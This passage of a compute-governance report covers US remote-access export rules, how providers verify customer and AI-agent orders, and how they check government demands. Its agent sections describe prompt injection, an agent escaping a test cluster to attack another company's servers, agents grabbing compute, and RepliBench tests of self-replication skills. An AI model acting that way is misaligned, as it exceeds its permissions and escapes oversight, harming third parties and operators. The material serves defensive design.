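The last row is unclear because the rule does not clearly state whether an operator must add together the access it gives to separate restricted customers (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). Katten recommends keeping a running total for each customer group across linked sites, which would include the two subsidiaries. Until BIS clarifies the point, adding up the access given to all covered companies is safer, though it may lead an operator to apply for a licence it does not need.

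Operators whose customers share a pool of chips must also choose whether to count the chips a customer typically uses or the most it can use. The threshold refers to "access", which supports using the higher figure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise companies to document the method they choose.

A limit based only on percentages would not satisfy the new section. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 10,000 H100s could follow that instruction and still give 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the threshold.

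### What a seller should ask

Under Note 3 to the new section, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain "sufficient information" about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to produce it for BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information to verify compliance, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the red flag before going ahead.

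An honest "we don't know" can therefore stop a sale, just as a refusal can. Skerry may be in this position with Moss, whose customers it has never seen. One approach is to assume that all of Moss's customers are Chinese, which would give them access to at most its 500 H100s, or 7,916,000 TPP. If Brae had 200 chips and no other customers were in doubt, the total would be 700 chips, or 11,082,400 TPP, which is still below the threshold. If Brae had 300, the total would exceed the threshold, and the seller would need Moss's customer list.

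The questions below combine the rule's requirements, steps that Katten recommends and some further precautions. "Halt" means the seller does not ship until it has resolved the problem or obtained a licence.

| Question to the data centre | Evidence to request | Answer that should halt the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the site, and where is the operator's ultimate parent headquartered? | Address and company-register extracts | The location or the parent is enough by itself to require a licence |
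| Which other sites share work, capacity or data with this one? | A description of the network | The operator cannot say, or will not discuss customers at the linked sites |
| How do you check your customers, and what did you find? | The written procedure and its results | The operator refuses, or has no records |
| Who owns and controls each customer, up to the ultimate parent? | An ownership chart with voting rights | The chain ends at a nominee or an unidentified owner |
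| Has any customer recently been sold, restructured or spun off? | Ownership records from before and after | The customer has a new parent on paper, but the same covered company still controls it |
| Does any customer resell capacity, and to whom? | The reseller's own checks | The reseller will not say, and the worst-case total exceeds a limit |
| Does any customer train models for another company, or provide models to one? | A signed statement of use, naming the client | The client is a covered company, or the customer will not name it, and the total could exceed a limit |
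| How much TPP can covered companies use, now and under signed contracts? | Allocation records for all linked sites | More than 12,000,000 |
| What share of the total compute does each covered company use? | The same records | More than 50 per cent |

The question about spin-offs reflects BIS's own concern that companies could escape the rule by reorganising. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that this is why data centres must look for control and other involvement as well as ownership.

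Sellers check a data centre's location first because sales to some countries need a licence whoever the customers are. The rule requires a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to prohibited users. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the seller files monthly reports, but the seller must still ask about the data centre's customers.

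Some operators will be unable to say who is using their data centres because their contracts give them no right to ask. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may have to amend agreements with their customers, who may then have to amend agreements with their own customers. Katten recommends terms that forbid resale to covered companies and let the operator audit or suspend a customer or terminate its contract.

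The presumption of knowledge works best against careless or secretive operators. A dishonest operator can supply a complete and plausible file, and a seller that wants the order has little reason to check it. Sellers can make such deception harder by checking a sample of files, such as by comparing the largest customers' ownership charts with public registers. This comparison would probably expose Brae, but an arrangement like Tarn's might appear only in a private contract between Tarn and its client.

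### Changes after the sale

Suppose Skerry lawfully buys 2,000 H100s at a time when Brae, its only covered customer, has 700 chips. In March, Skerry wants to give Brae another 100. No hardware will move, but BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, so Skerry needs a licence. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. A customer could also become a covered company during its contract if a Chinese group bought it, so an operator has to repeat its ownership checks throughout the contract.

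A seller that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that any later change to the restricted use will require BIS authorisation and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance, according to another article in National Law Review (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the seller must tell the recipient that whoever uses or transfers the goods for the restricted use has to obtain the licence. This notice makes it hard for the recipient to claim later that it did not know the rule. Katten advises that the notice must be in writing.

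**Existing services.** A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to covered companies before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. An application still pending on that day is not enough, and an operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant volume", though WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS probably means the 12,000,000 threshold. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

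The licence requirement does not apply to compute that a data centre provides exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as the software an online shop uses to rank products. The seller must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it performed. A system that generates any new content, such as text, images or software, does not qualify, so a shop that used the same system to write product descriptions would lose the exception.

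This exception is hard to police because providers must rely largely on what the customer declares. Its terms are also uncertain. Katten found that the preamble contradicts the regulation by stating that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. Katten therefore recommends confirming that the exception is available before relying on it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the policy on H200 chips

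The November rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes it as a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Under the small-order exception, a single recipient could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

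The rescission removes the country tiers, the control on model weights, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and a programme for approving data centres in advance. BIS kept the rule that extends US controls to certain advanced chips made abroad. It also kept an exception that lets companies ship chips for manufacturing.

The Diffusion Rule depended largely on the country receiving the chips. Norway was on its list of allies, so a data centre like Skerry could generally have received chips without a licence. Under the new section, being in Norway does not help Skerry if the data centre provides too much compute to covered companies.

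In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on some direct chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips of roughly the H200's class. To qualify for case-by-case review, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the volume sold to customers for use in the United States, and the sales must not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. The buyer must also use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, such as those that other US end-use rules prohibit.

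The buyer in China therefore has to do the screening itself, and a US supplier may struggle to tell whether the buyer has done it. Under the policy, a Chinese company could also apply to own H200s in Shanghai while Skerry applied to rent it H200s in Norway, and BIS would consider both applications case by case.

### Data centres in the United States, and BIS's legal power

Section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It does not cover data centres inside the United States because, as National Law Review explains, chips installed there have not been exported. Brae's parent could therefore rent 10,000 chips in Texas without triggering the section. Only the unfinished January 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify such a customer. WilmerHale notes that the section has no exception for data centres that American companies run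 abroad, so the same cloud company may have to trace a customer's owners in Norway but not in Texas.

Lawyers also question whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access at all. In a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, the agency concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations because the provider ships no "commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover foreign adversaries' remote use of technologies such as AI chips. The bill has had some bipartisan support but has not become law. If BIS needed the bill to regulate remote access, it may lack the authority for parts of the new rule.

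The best argument for BIS is that it is still regulating goods. Section 744.24 requires a licence for a chip because of how somebody will use it, and export law has long controlled end use. The argument is convincing when a supplier is about to ship hardware to a data centre whose customers it knows. It is weaker when the chips have been in Skerry's racks for years and only the customer changes, because BIS must then describe a new rental agreement as a transfer of goods.

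BIS's reading of the 2023 provision can also be challenged on how it treats past deployments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about them "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion when it rented most of its data centre to a Chinese company may have learned only in November 2026 that BIS considers the original export of the chips a violation. BIS advises companies in violation to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, but a company that does so could be admitting to an offence that a court might find never occurred. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

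## Checking that a person or an AI agent speaks for the customer

A provider can know who Larch is and who owns it without being able to tell whether a particular order comes from Larch. Orders arrive from employees, from their programs and increasingly from AI agents, and an attacker may have taken over any of them. The provider has to trace each order to someone authorized to give it, with checks quick enough not to hold up Larch's work.

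### Logging in

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of assurance for a login. NIST finished the current edition, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. It is written for US federal agencies, but other organisations may adopt it. In the table, a "factor" is something the user knows, such as a password, something she has, such as a phone, or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint.

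| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | One factor | Two different factors | Two factors, including a secret key that cannot leave its device |
| Phishing-resistant login | Optional | The provider must offer it | Compulsory |
| Deliberate act by the user, such as pressing a button | Optional | Recommended | Compulsory |
| Longest session before a new login | 30 days | 24 hours | 12 hours |
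| Logout after inactivity | Optional | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

Phishing here means luring someone to a fake login page. If a Larch administrator logs in with a password and a six-digit code, she may type both into the fake page, and the attacker can then enter them on the real one. Temoshok and colleagues therefore do not count any typed code as phishing-resistant. A security key, a small device that holds a private key, prevents this attack. Under the web standard WebAuthn, the device selects its secret by the site's verified address, so on the fake page it won't use a secret that works on the real one. The attacker gets nothing useful, even if she believes the page is real.

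Level 3 is a sensible minimum for anyone who can release model weights, delete storage or change other people's permissions. It protects against theft but not against an employee who willingly hands over her device and password, which the guidelines are not meant to prevent.

After a login, the provider gives the user's browser a temporary secret so that she does not have to log in again at every click. A thief who copies this secret can act as her until it expires, so the provider keeps its lifetime short. The provider can also ask for a fresh login just before a dangerous action. The guidelines require the provider to check a session identifier in every form the browser submits, which blocks the malicious-link attack described in the first section.

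Many large customers use their own login system to confirm their employees' identities to the provider. Temoshok and colleagues point out that an employee's session on the customer's system is separate from her session at the provider. If Larch dismisses an engineer at noon and logs her out of its own system, her session at the provider may continue until evening. Larch needs a direct way to tell the provider to end it.

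### Roles and short-lived credentials

Larch's head of infrastructure could pause a run at 2 a.m. but could not delete one. Security engineers call this least privilege. Each person has only the powers their job requires, so a thief who takes over their account gets only those powers. Larch and its provider might agree on the following scheme.

| Order | Who at Larch may give it | What else the provider requires |
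|---|---|---|
| Start or pause one's own jobs, up to 500 chips | Any researcher | Level 2 login |
| Pause any run | Head of infrastructure or security team | Level 3 login, and a call back if anything looks wrong |
| Block outgoing traffic or suspend a colleague's key | Security team | Level 3 login; takes effect at once, with notice to everyone affected |
| Add an administrator or change a contact number | An administrator | A second administrator, notice to all contacts and a 48-hour wait |
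| Send model weights outside Larch | Research director | Three of five named approvers |
| Delete a storage volume | Head of infrastructure | Three of five approvers, then seven days in which Larch can still recover the data |

Even a narrow role is risky if an engineer holds it all year but uses it only twice. Google Cloud offers an open-source tool that grants roles temporarily. The engineer's request names her, the reviewers, the role and resource she wants, and when her access starts and ends. The tool signs the request so that nobody can extend the access or substitute a more powerful role unnoticed.

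Programs need the same treatment. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns about long-lived API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service. Anyone who has a key can use it, and developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a 90-day key leaks at a random moment and nobody notices, the thief can use it for 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour key. The provider can also require the program to prove that it holds a private key, so that a copied credential is useless by itself.

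### Second channels, waiting periods and logs

Some orders can do so much damage that a correct login should not be enough to authorise them. The provider confirms these through a separate channel, usually by telephone, and reads back exactly what it is about to do. An attacker who controls the administrator's laptop can alter what she sees on the screen, but to defeat the call he would also have to control her telephone, which attackers sometimes manage. Temoshok and colleagues class the public telephone network as a "restricted" way to confirm a login, which means an organisation using it must accept the risk, offer an alternative and plan for its replacement. A call to a known colleague at a known number is still worth making, but it shouldn't replace the login.

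A waiting period gives people time to notice a fraud. Suppose the provider tells five people at Larch about a new administrator, and each has an 80 per cent chance of reading the message within the 48-hour wait. If they act independently, the chance that nobody reads it in time is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. An attacker would try to change the contact addresses first, so a change of address needs its own waiting period, with notices sent to both the old and new addresses.

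Delays are appropriate for orders that give someone more power or destroy something, but orders that only restrict access should usually take effect at once. Temoshok and colleagues reason that leaving a stolen login device active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. An intruder could exploit the lack of delay to suspend the keys of everyone who might stop him, so at least one person at Larch should have a way to restore access that the security team's accounts can't switch off.

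For each order, the provider should record the person or program, the credential, the exact text, any approvals, the time and the result. It should store the log where Larch's administrators cannot edit it, because an attacker may be logged in as one of them. Somebody also has to read the log. In the approval system from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the people who vote on an order receive no email about the result and have to look it up, according to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*.

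### Lost keys and help desks

People lose phones and break security keys, so every login system has a procedure for letting them back in without the usual proof. An attacker who cannot get past the login will try the recovery procedure instead.

The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues let the owner of a level 2 account recover it with two recovery codes obtained by different methods, with one code and a login device she still has, or by repeating the original identity check. The same options apply to most level 3 accounts, but an owner who originally proved her identity at the highest level, in person, has to pass a biometric comparison. An administrator may therefore need a security key to log in every morning, while an attacker could replace that key with two codes, one from a printed sheet in her drawer and one from a text message. A provider that wants level 3 security has to set a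 stricter recovery rule than the guidelines require.

Help desks are harder to secure because a person makes the decision. An impostor calls to say he cannot log in, just as an employee who has lost her phone would, and the staff's job is to get callers working again.

Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, suffered a major cyberattack in August 2023. In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, it alleged that someone had called the help desk run by its contractor, Cognizant, posed as an employee, and got new credentials from staff who did not verify the caller's identity. Clorox put its losses at $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service, not to manage its cybersecurity. Whichever side is right, a compute provider that relies on Larch's login system also relies on Larch's help desk, including any contractor that staffs it.

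For an administrator's account at the provider itself, recovery could work like this:

1. The provider ends the call and rings back on a number that has been on file for at least 30 days.
2. A second Larch administrator logs in at level 3 and confirms the request.
3. The provider notifies every contact at Larch. The guidelines require a notification after any recovery.
4. The administrator gets a new key, but for 48 hours it cannot release weights, delete data or change permissions.

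The help desk's software should make it impossible to skip a step. Staff who have no override can't give in to a caller who is angry, charming or apparently very senior.

If an attacker has taken over the whole account, no administrator's login is reliable. AWS (2025) gives the customer another way to reach backups kept in an isolated vault. The customer sets up a clean account, and a team of approvers chosen in advance authorises sharing the backups with it.

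### Three approvals out of five

Quorum approval requires a set number of people from a larger group to approve an action. Cloud companies call it multi-party approval. In AWS's version, an employee requests a protected action, and AWS emails the approvers and holds the action until they decide. The approvers see the requester's name, the requested action, the account the request came from and the requester's comment. If three of five approvers must agree, the action runs automatically after the third approval. AWS closes the vote after 24 hours and counts a missing response as a rejection.

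Even with approval, the requester still needs ordinary permission for the action. AWS checks for it when she makes the request and again when the vote succeeds. In April, AWS (2026) extended the approval system to importing root certificates in its payment service. A root certificate determines whose signatures a system will trust, so anyone who could import one alone could make forged messages look genuine.

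The benefit of a quorum can be calculated. If each of n approvers gives consent independently with probability p, the chance of at least k consents is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. Suppose an attacker controls each approver with probability 2 per cent. Under a three-of-five rule, the chance that he controls enough of them is

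10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000078,

or about 0.008 per cent, roughly 1 in 13,000.

The same formula shows how often an honest request succeeds. If the provider can reach each approver within an hour with probability 80 per cent, and everyone it reaches agrees, then

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942,

so about 94 per cent of true requests go through in time. Other rules give other combinations:

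| Rule | Chance that an attacker can approve a false order | Chance that a true order succeeds within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 2% | 80% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 90% |
| Three of three | 0.0008% | 51% |
| Two of five | 0.38% | 99% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 94% |
| Four of five | 0.00008% | 74% |
| Five of five | 0.0000003% | 33% |

Requiring approval from three of five people is better than relying on a single approver in both columns. Requiring all five to approve makes fraud extremely unlikely, but two in three honest requests then fail. AWS requires a team to have at least three approvers and recommends setting the number of required approvals below the team's total.

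The 94 per cent also depends on all five people still being there. If one has left the company and not been replaced, three of the remaining four must approve, and the success rate falls to 82 per cent. If two have left, it falls to 51 per cent. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test votes that reveal inactive approvers. The company recommends holding one every 90 days.

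If the provider had a full day instead of an hour, it might have a 99 per cent chance of reaching each approver, and a true request would then almost never fail. A day is soon enough for deleting a storage volume, but too late for stopping an intruder. AWS says that multi-party approval might not be the best choice for operations that must run immediately.

### When the approvers share a login system

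The calculation assumes that an attacker must defeat each approver separately. In most companies, though, everyone logs in through one system, and its administrators can reset anyone's credentials. An attacker who takes over one administrator's account can reset three approvers' credentials and vote as each of them.

Suppose this happens with probability 1 per cent. The chance that an attacker can approve a false order is then

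0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000078 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1 per cent, which is 130 times the figure for independent approvers. Adding approvers would hardly help, because nearly all the risk now comes from the login system.

AWS (2026) addressed this problem in February by requiring each approver to enter a six-digit code, sent to her registered email address, before her vote counts. She has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. According to AWS, this stops administrators from impersonating approvers by resetting their credentials. It works only if those administrators cannot also read the approvers' email, and in many companies the same department manages both logins and email. A typed code is also not phishing-resistant under NIST's definition. For the release of model weights, it would be safer for each approver to sign the exact order with a key on her own device. The provider would register that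 key directly, and Larch's login administrators would be unable to replace it.

Approvers can fail together in other ways. If they all work in one city, the chance of reaching three of them at 2 a.m. is much lower than the formula gives. They may also all approve the same misleading description. Three people reviewing the blank field in the UniSuper case would probably have approved it, unless they could see on the form that the system would delete the private cloud after a year.

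### AI agents with a customer's credentials

An AI agent's credential shows only that somebody gave it access, so the agent can still send orders that nobody wanted. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the files or web pages an agent reads, and the agent treats it as instructions. An agent can also misread a legitimate instruction, or reach its goal in a way that nobody thought to forbid. In all these cases, the provider receives a valid request from a program that its customer has authorised.

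Many companies make the problem worse by letting an agent use an employee's login, so the log records everything the agent does under the employee's name. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to do this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These are the standards that already let a calendar program read someone's airline bookings without her airline password. Suppose Ms Reed, an engineer at Larch, wants an agent to delete old test files. It would carry three digital tokens, which are signed records that the provider can check:

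- **A user token** identifies Ms Reed. The login system issues it, as for an ordinary login.
- **An agent token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- **A delegation token** gives the agent its powers. Ms Reed signs it, and it refers to both of the other tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where the provider can check whether she has withdrawn it.

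When the agent asks to delete a file, the provider checks all three tokens. It confirms that the permission has not expired and that Ms Reed has not revoked it. Then it compares the request with the stated limits, for example "delete files in the folder old-tests, until 18:00 today". It should also check that Ms Reed is currently allowed to give the order herself, since she cannot delegate a power she does not have. If the agent tries to copy model weights, the provider refuses, whatever the agent's reason.

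South and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit Larch could set, limits on tasks ("tidy up old files") and limits on resources ("this folder and no other"). Ordinary software can enforce a resource limit exactly, but a task limit usually needs interpretation. If an AI model does the interpreting, the same planted text that misled the agent may also mislead the model. They therefore recommend strict resource limits as the foundation. A language model can help by turning a plain-English instruction into formal rules, which Ms Reed corrects and approves before the agent starts.

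Even with resource limits, an agent can still do damage, such as deleting the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to use. South and colleagues present a design but leave open how reliably a language model would translate the rules, so a provider that adopts it should begin with actions it can undo.

A person could instead approve every step, but people stop reading requests when they get too many. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each request takes a minute to examine, Ms Reed would need over three hours a day for approvals, and she will soon click "allow" automatically. NIST compares this to attacks in which someone floods a user with login prompts until the user accepts one. South and colleagues propose letting fixed rules decide routine cases and asking a person only about rare or sensitive ones.

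Agents can also undermine quorum approval. An approver who lets an agent handle her email and browser may have given it everything it needs to vote in her place, including the emailed code. If three approvers use agents built on the same model, one planted text might fool all three agents. The contract should require approvers to vote personally, with a device that needs a physical touch.

NIST has not yet produced practical guidance on checking that an AI agent speaks for a customer. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to set minimal permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. They received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE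 still invites comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses the term "SI agents", for "super intelligence". Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources from their initial work, but every customer's agent is external to a compute provider. Until there is a standard, the provider can require customers to register their agents and accept responsibility for them.

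### Agents that exceed their instructions

Suppose Larch rents a cluster to test how well its AI agents can break into computers. The agents are meant to attack only practice targets inside the cluster, but some get out and attack another company's servers. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a security flaw or pick up a forgotten credential to gain more power.

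Larch may not learn of the attack until the victim complains. If the provider notices odd traffic first and asks whether it is authorised, Larch may answer in good faith that it is running an approved test. The provider therefore needs limits that don't depend on the customer noticing a problem, such as a list of outside addresses that a test cluster may contact.

An agent can also acquire more computing power than anyone intended. The simplest way is to start machines on its customer's account, if its credential allows it. The provider can cap each agent's chips and spending, and refuse to let an agent create new credentials or raise its own caps.

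An agent could instead try to open its own account. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the skills this would take. The models it tested could rent machines from cloud companies, but struggled to pass know-your-customer checks. This is some evidence for Egan and Heim's proposal that an applicant for large amounts of compute should have to be a genuine legal entity. But the best model in the test was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Providers should not assume that a current agent would fail the same checks, especially if a person lends it a name or a bank account.

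### An executive against the board

Larch's board votes one afternoon to suspend the chief executive, but nobody tells the provider. At nine that evening, he logs in with his own security key and orders the provider to copy the model weights to storage belonging to a new company. The login is genuine, and the order is what he intends.

Companies sometimes have disputes over who is in charge. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days the company announced his return under a new board. If the two sides had sent a provider contradictory orders that week, the provider would have had to decide which side spoke for the company.

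The law partly protects providers. In English and American law, a company that makes an officer appear to have authority is generally bound by his orders if the provider has no reason to doubt him. This rule covers a chief executive who rents more chips. It is much less certain to cover one who gives the company's model weights, its most valuable file, to a stranger, and it generally doesn't apply once the provider knows that the executive has been suspended. Protection from a lawsuit also does not recover weights that have already been handed over.

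The contract can settle most of these questions while everyone is still on good terms:

- **Reserved orders.** It lists the orders that no single person can give, whatever his title. Releasing weights, deleting backups and closing the account belong on it.
- **Changes to the list.** The chief executive cannot remove an approver alone. A change needs the board's consent and takes effect after a delay.
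- **Notice from the board.** It names who may report that an officer has lost his powers, through which channel, and how quickly the provider must act on the report.
- **Contradictory orders.** If two people with authority disagree, the provider keeps existing runs going and preserves all data. It refuses exports, deletions and changes of permission until it receives a board resolution through the agreed channel or a court order.
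- **Liability.** The provider is not liable to Larch for a delay or refusal that follows the agreed procedure.

The choice of approvers also matters. If three of Larch's five approvers report to the chief executive, he may be able to pressure all three, and a plain three-of-five rule then gives no protection. The contract could also require at least one approval from the other two, whom the board appoints. At the earlier figure of 2 per cent each, the chance that someone on his side controls at least one of them is 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 per cent. The added requirement slightly lowers the chance that an honest request succeeds within an hour, from 94 to 92 per cent.

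A freeze on contradictory orders lets any officer with authority obstruct colleagues, so it needs a time limit, perhaps 72 hours. The contract must also specify what happens if the dispute outlasts the freeze. One option is to extend the freeze only for the reserved orders and return to the list of approvers from before the dispute, so that neither side gains by changing the list during it.

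## Checking that a government order is genuine and lawful

Larch registers its keys and approvers with the provider before it sends any orders, but governments rarely do this. A provider may first hear from a court, ministry or police force on the day it has to obey an order from it, with no key on file and no contract that lists who may sign. Criminals have exploited this for years by posing as the police.

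### Forged emergency requests

When a life is in danger, police in the United States can send a company an emergency data request, which asks for customer data without a warrant. US law allows the company to answer but does not require it to. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were probably breaking into US and foreign government email accounts and sending false requests from them. One seller on a criminal forum offered US government logins, help with writing the request, and stolen subpoenas to go with it. Another claimed to control government mailboxes in more than 25 countries.

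Companies still disclose customer data to fraudsters who write from real government email addresses. The British financial company Revolut confirmed in September 2026 that it had done so (Martin, 2026, *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*). Notices to customers listed passport copies, verification selfies, bank statements and transaction histories. In 2021 and 2022, hackers linked to the group Lapsus$ used the same method on Apple, Meta and Discord.

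A forger can succeed without breaking into anyone's email account. In 2025 a member of a group that sells people's private details wrote to the American internet company Charter, posing as a Florida police officer. The group had registered a web domain that closely resembled the sheriff's, used real officers' names and badge numbers, and faked the sheriff's telephone number. Within minutes, Charter handed over a customer's name, home address, telephone numbers and email address. *Hackers are pretending to be cops* (Jacobs) recounts the case from an investigation by Wired. The hacker claimed that his group had made as many as 500 such requests.

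Fake emergency requests work because they give the company a reason to skip the checks that would expose them. A judge signs a warrant, so staff can ring the court to check it, but an emergency request has no court file. Some forgers described by the FBI wrote that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered at once, which makes checking feel dangerous. Staff also cannot recognise every genuine sender. Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022) puts the number of US police organisations at about 18,000, and their email addresses follow no common pattern.

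All of these forgers wanted data, and none ordered a company to stop a computation, so the cases are only indirect evidence about stop orders. But usage records and model weights are data too, and a forger could request them in the same way. For any order, an email from a genuine government address shows only that the sender can use that mailbox. If a false order stopped a computation, the customer would notice and complain, whereas people whose data a company has disclosed may not find out for weeks.

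### A procedure for checking an order

A provider should settle its procedure in advance and apply it to emergencies as well:

1. **Receive orders in one place.** The provider publishes one address or portal for government orders and staffs it day and night. Employees who receive an order anywhere else forward it there and take no other action.
2. **Preserve the data.** If the order concerns data, staff make a protected copy but send nothing out. This does little harm if the order is false, and it removes one reason to hurry.
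3. **Call the office back.** Staff use contact details they already hold or find independently, such as a court's main switchboard. The FBI recommends contacting both the sender and the originating authority. Replying to the sender is not enough, because a forger who controls the mailbox will confirm his own request.
4. **Check the official.** The office confirms that this person works there and sent this order. Staff read back the reference number and the exact demand, then check that the law gives this office the power to make it.
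5. **Check the document.** The FBI suggests looking for doctored signatures and for legal references that do not fit the sender, such as American statutes in a foreign request. These checks catch careless forgers. A false request to PayPal had a case number and a legal code, though PayPal still refused it.
6. **Check jurisdiction and scope.** Staff establish whether the law binds this company, and which account, dates, files or machines the order covers.
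7. **Log everything.** The provider keeps the same record as for a customer's order, and adds each call and who decided.
8. **Comply, narrow or challenge.** The provider does only what the order requires, asks the authority to narrow a demand that is too broad, or contests it. It tells the customer unless the law forbids this.

The last step matters because a real official can send a defective order. In July 2026, the US Justice Department withdrew subpoenas to New York Times reporters after a judge questioned whether it had followed the rules for subpoenaing journalists, according to Techdirt's *subpoenas* archive.

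Customers can often contest an order better than the provider can, if they hear about it in time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that Google had given a student's data to US immigration authorities without telling him first, according to Android Authority's *This Google user data scandal shows why more people are using GrapheneOS* (2026). The student said he had lost his chance to challenge the request. Google replied that it notifies users unless a legal order or exceptional circumstances prevent it, and that it objects to some subpoenas entirely. Compute providers should state in their contracts when they will notify customers of an order, so that staff do not have to decide under pressure.

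### Which instruments a provider may meet

A document that looks official may have no legal force, or may bind a different company from the one that received it. Even within the United States, police powers to obtain online data come from many federal and state laws (Mir and Mackey, 2025, *How Cops Can Get Your Private Online Data*). The table gives the general legal position for the documents a compute provider is most likely to receive.

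| Instrument | Who signs it | Whom it binds | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warrant or court order for data | A judge | The company it names, which may be the developer or the compute provider | Ask the court to cancel or narrow it |
| US subpoena | A prosecutor, agency official or court clerk, often with no judge involved | The company it names | Ask a court to cancel or narrow it. An agency usually needs a court to enforce its own subpoena |
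| US emergency data request | A police officer | Nobody | Decline |
| "Is informed" letter | A senior official of BIS, the US export-control agency | The company it names, often a hardware supplier | Apply for a licence or appeal within BIS. Courts have little power to review it |
| Measure under Article 93 of the EU AI Act | The European Commission | The developer of the model | Negotiate with the Commission, then go to the EU courts |
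| European Production Order | A judge or, for some data, a prosecutor | A provider that serves customers in the EU | Object on a limited list of grounds |

BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence, without first changing the published rules. In April 2025, the government used this process to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. BIS has the same power under the November remote-access rule. A compute provider could receive a letter if it ships servers abroad or changes how a foreign data centre uses them.

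These letters are usually not public, so the recipient cannot look one up. Several of the regulations also let BIS give the notice orally and follow it with a signed letter within two working days. A company that receives such a call should call BIS back on a published number and hold the shipment until it has an answer. A short delay over a false notice is better than ignoring a real one, which could be an export offence. A real notice is hard to contest because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the ordinary court review of agency decisions, though a company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

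Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to meet their duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU courts can review the fine, but it is less certain that a developer could challenge the request before being fined.

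The AI Act uses the word "provider" for the company that develops a model, which could confuse a compute provider's staff. A demand under Article 93 is meant for the developer, so if a compute provider receives one, either the Commission has written to the wrong company or the letter is forged. If the letter is genuine, staff should forward it to the developer. The developer can then order its own run or service to stop, and the compute provider checks that order as it would any other customer's.

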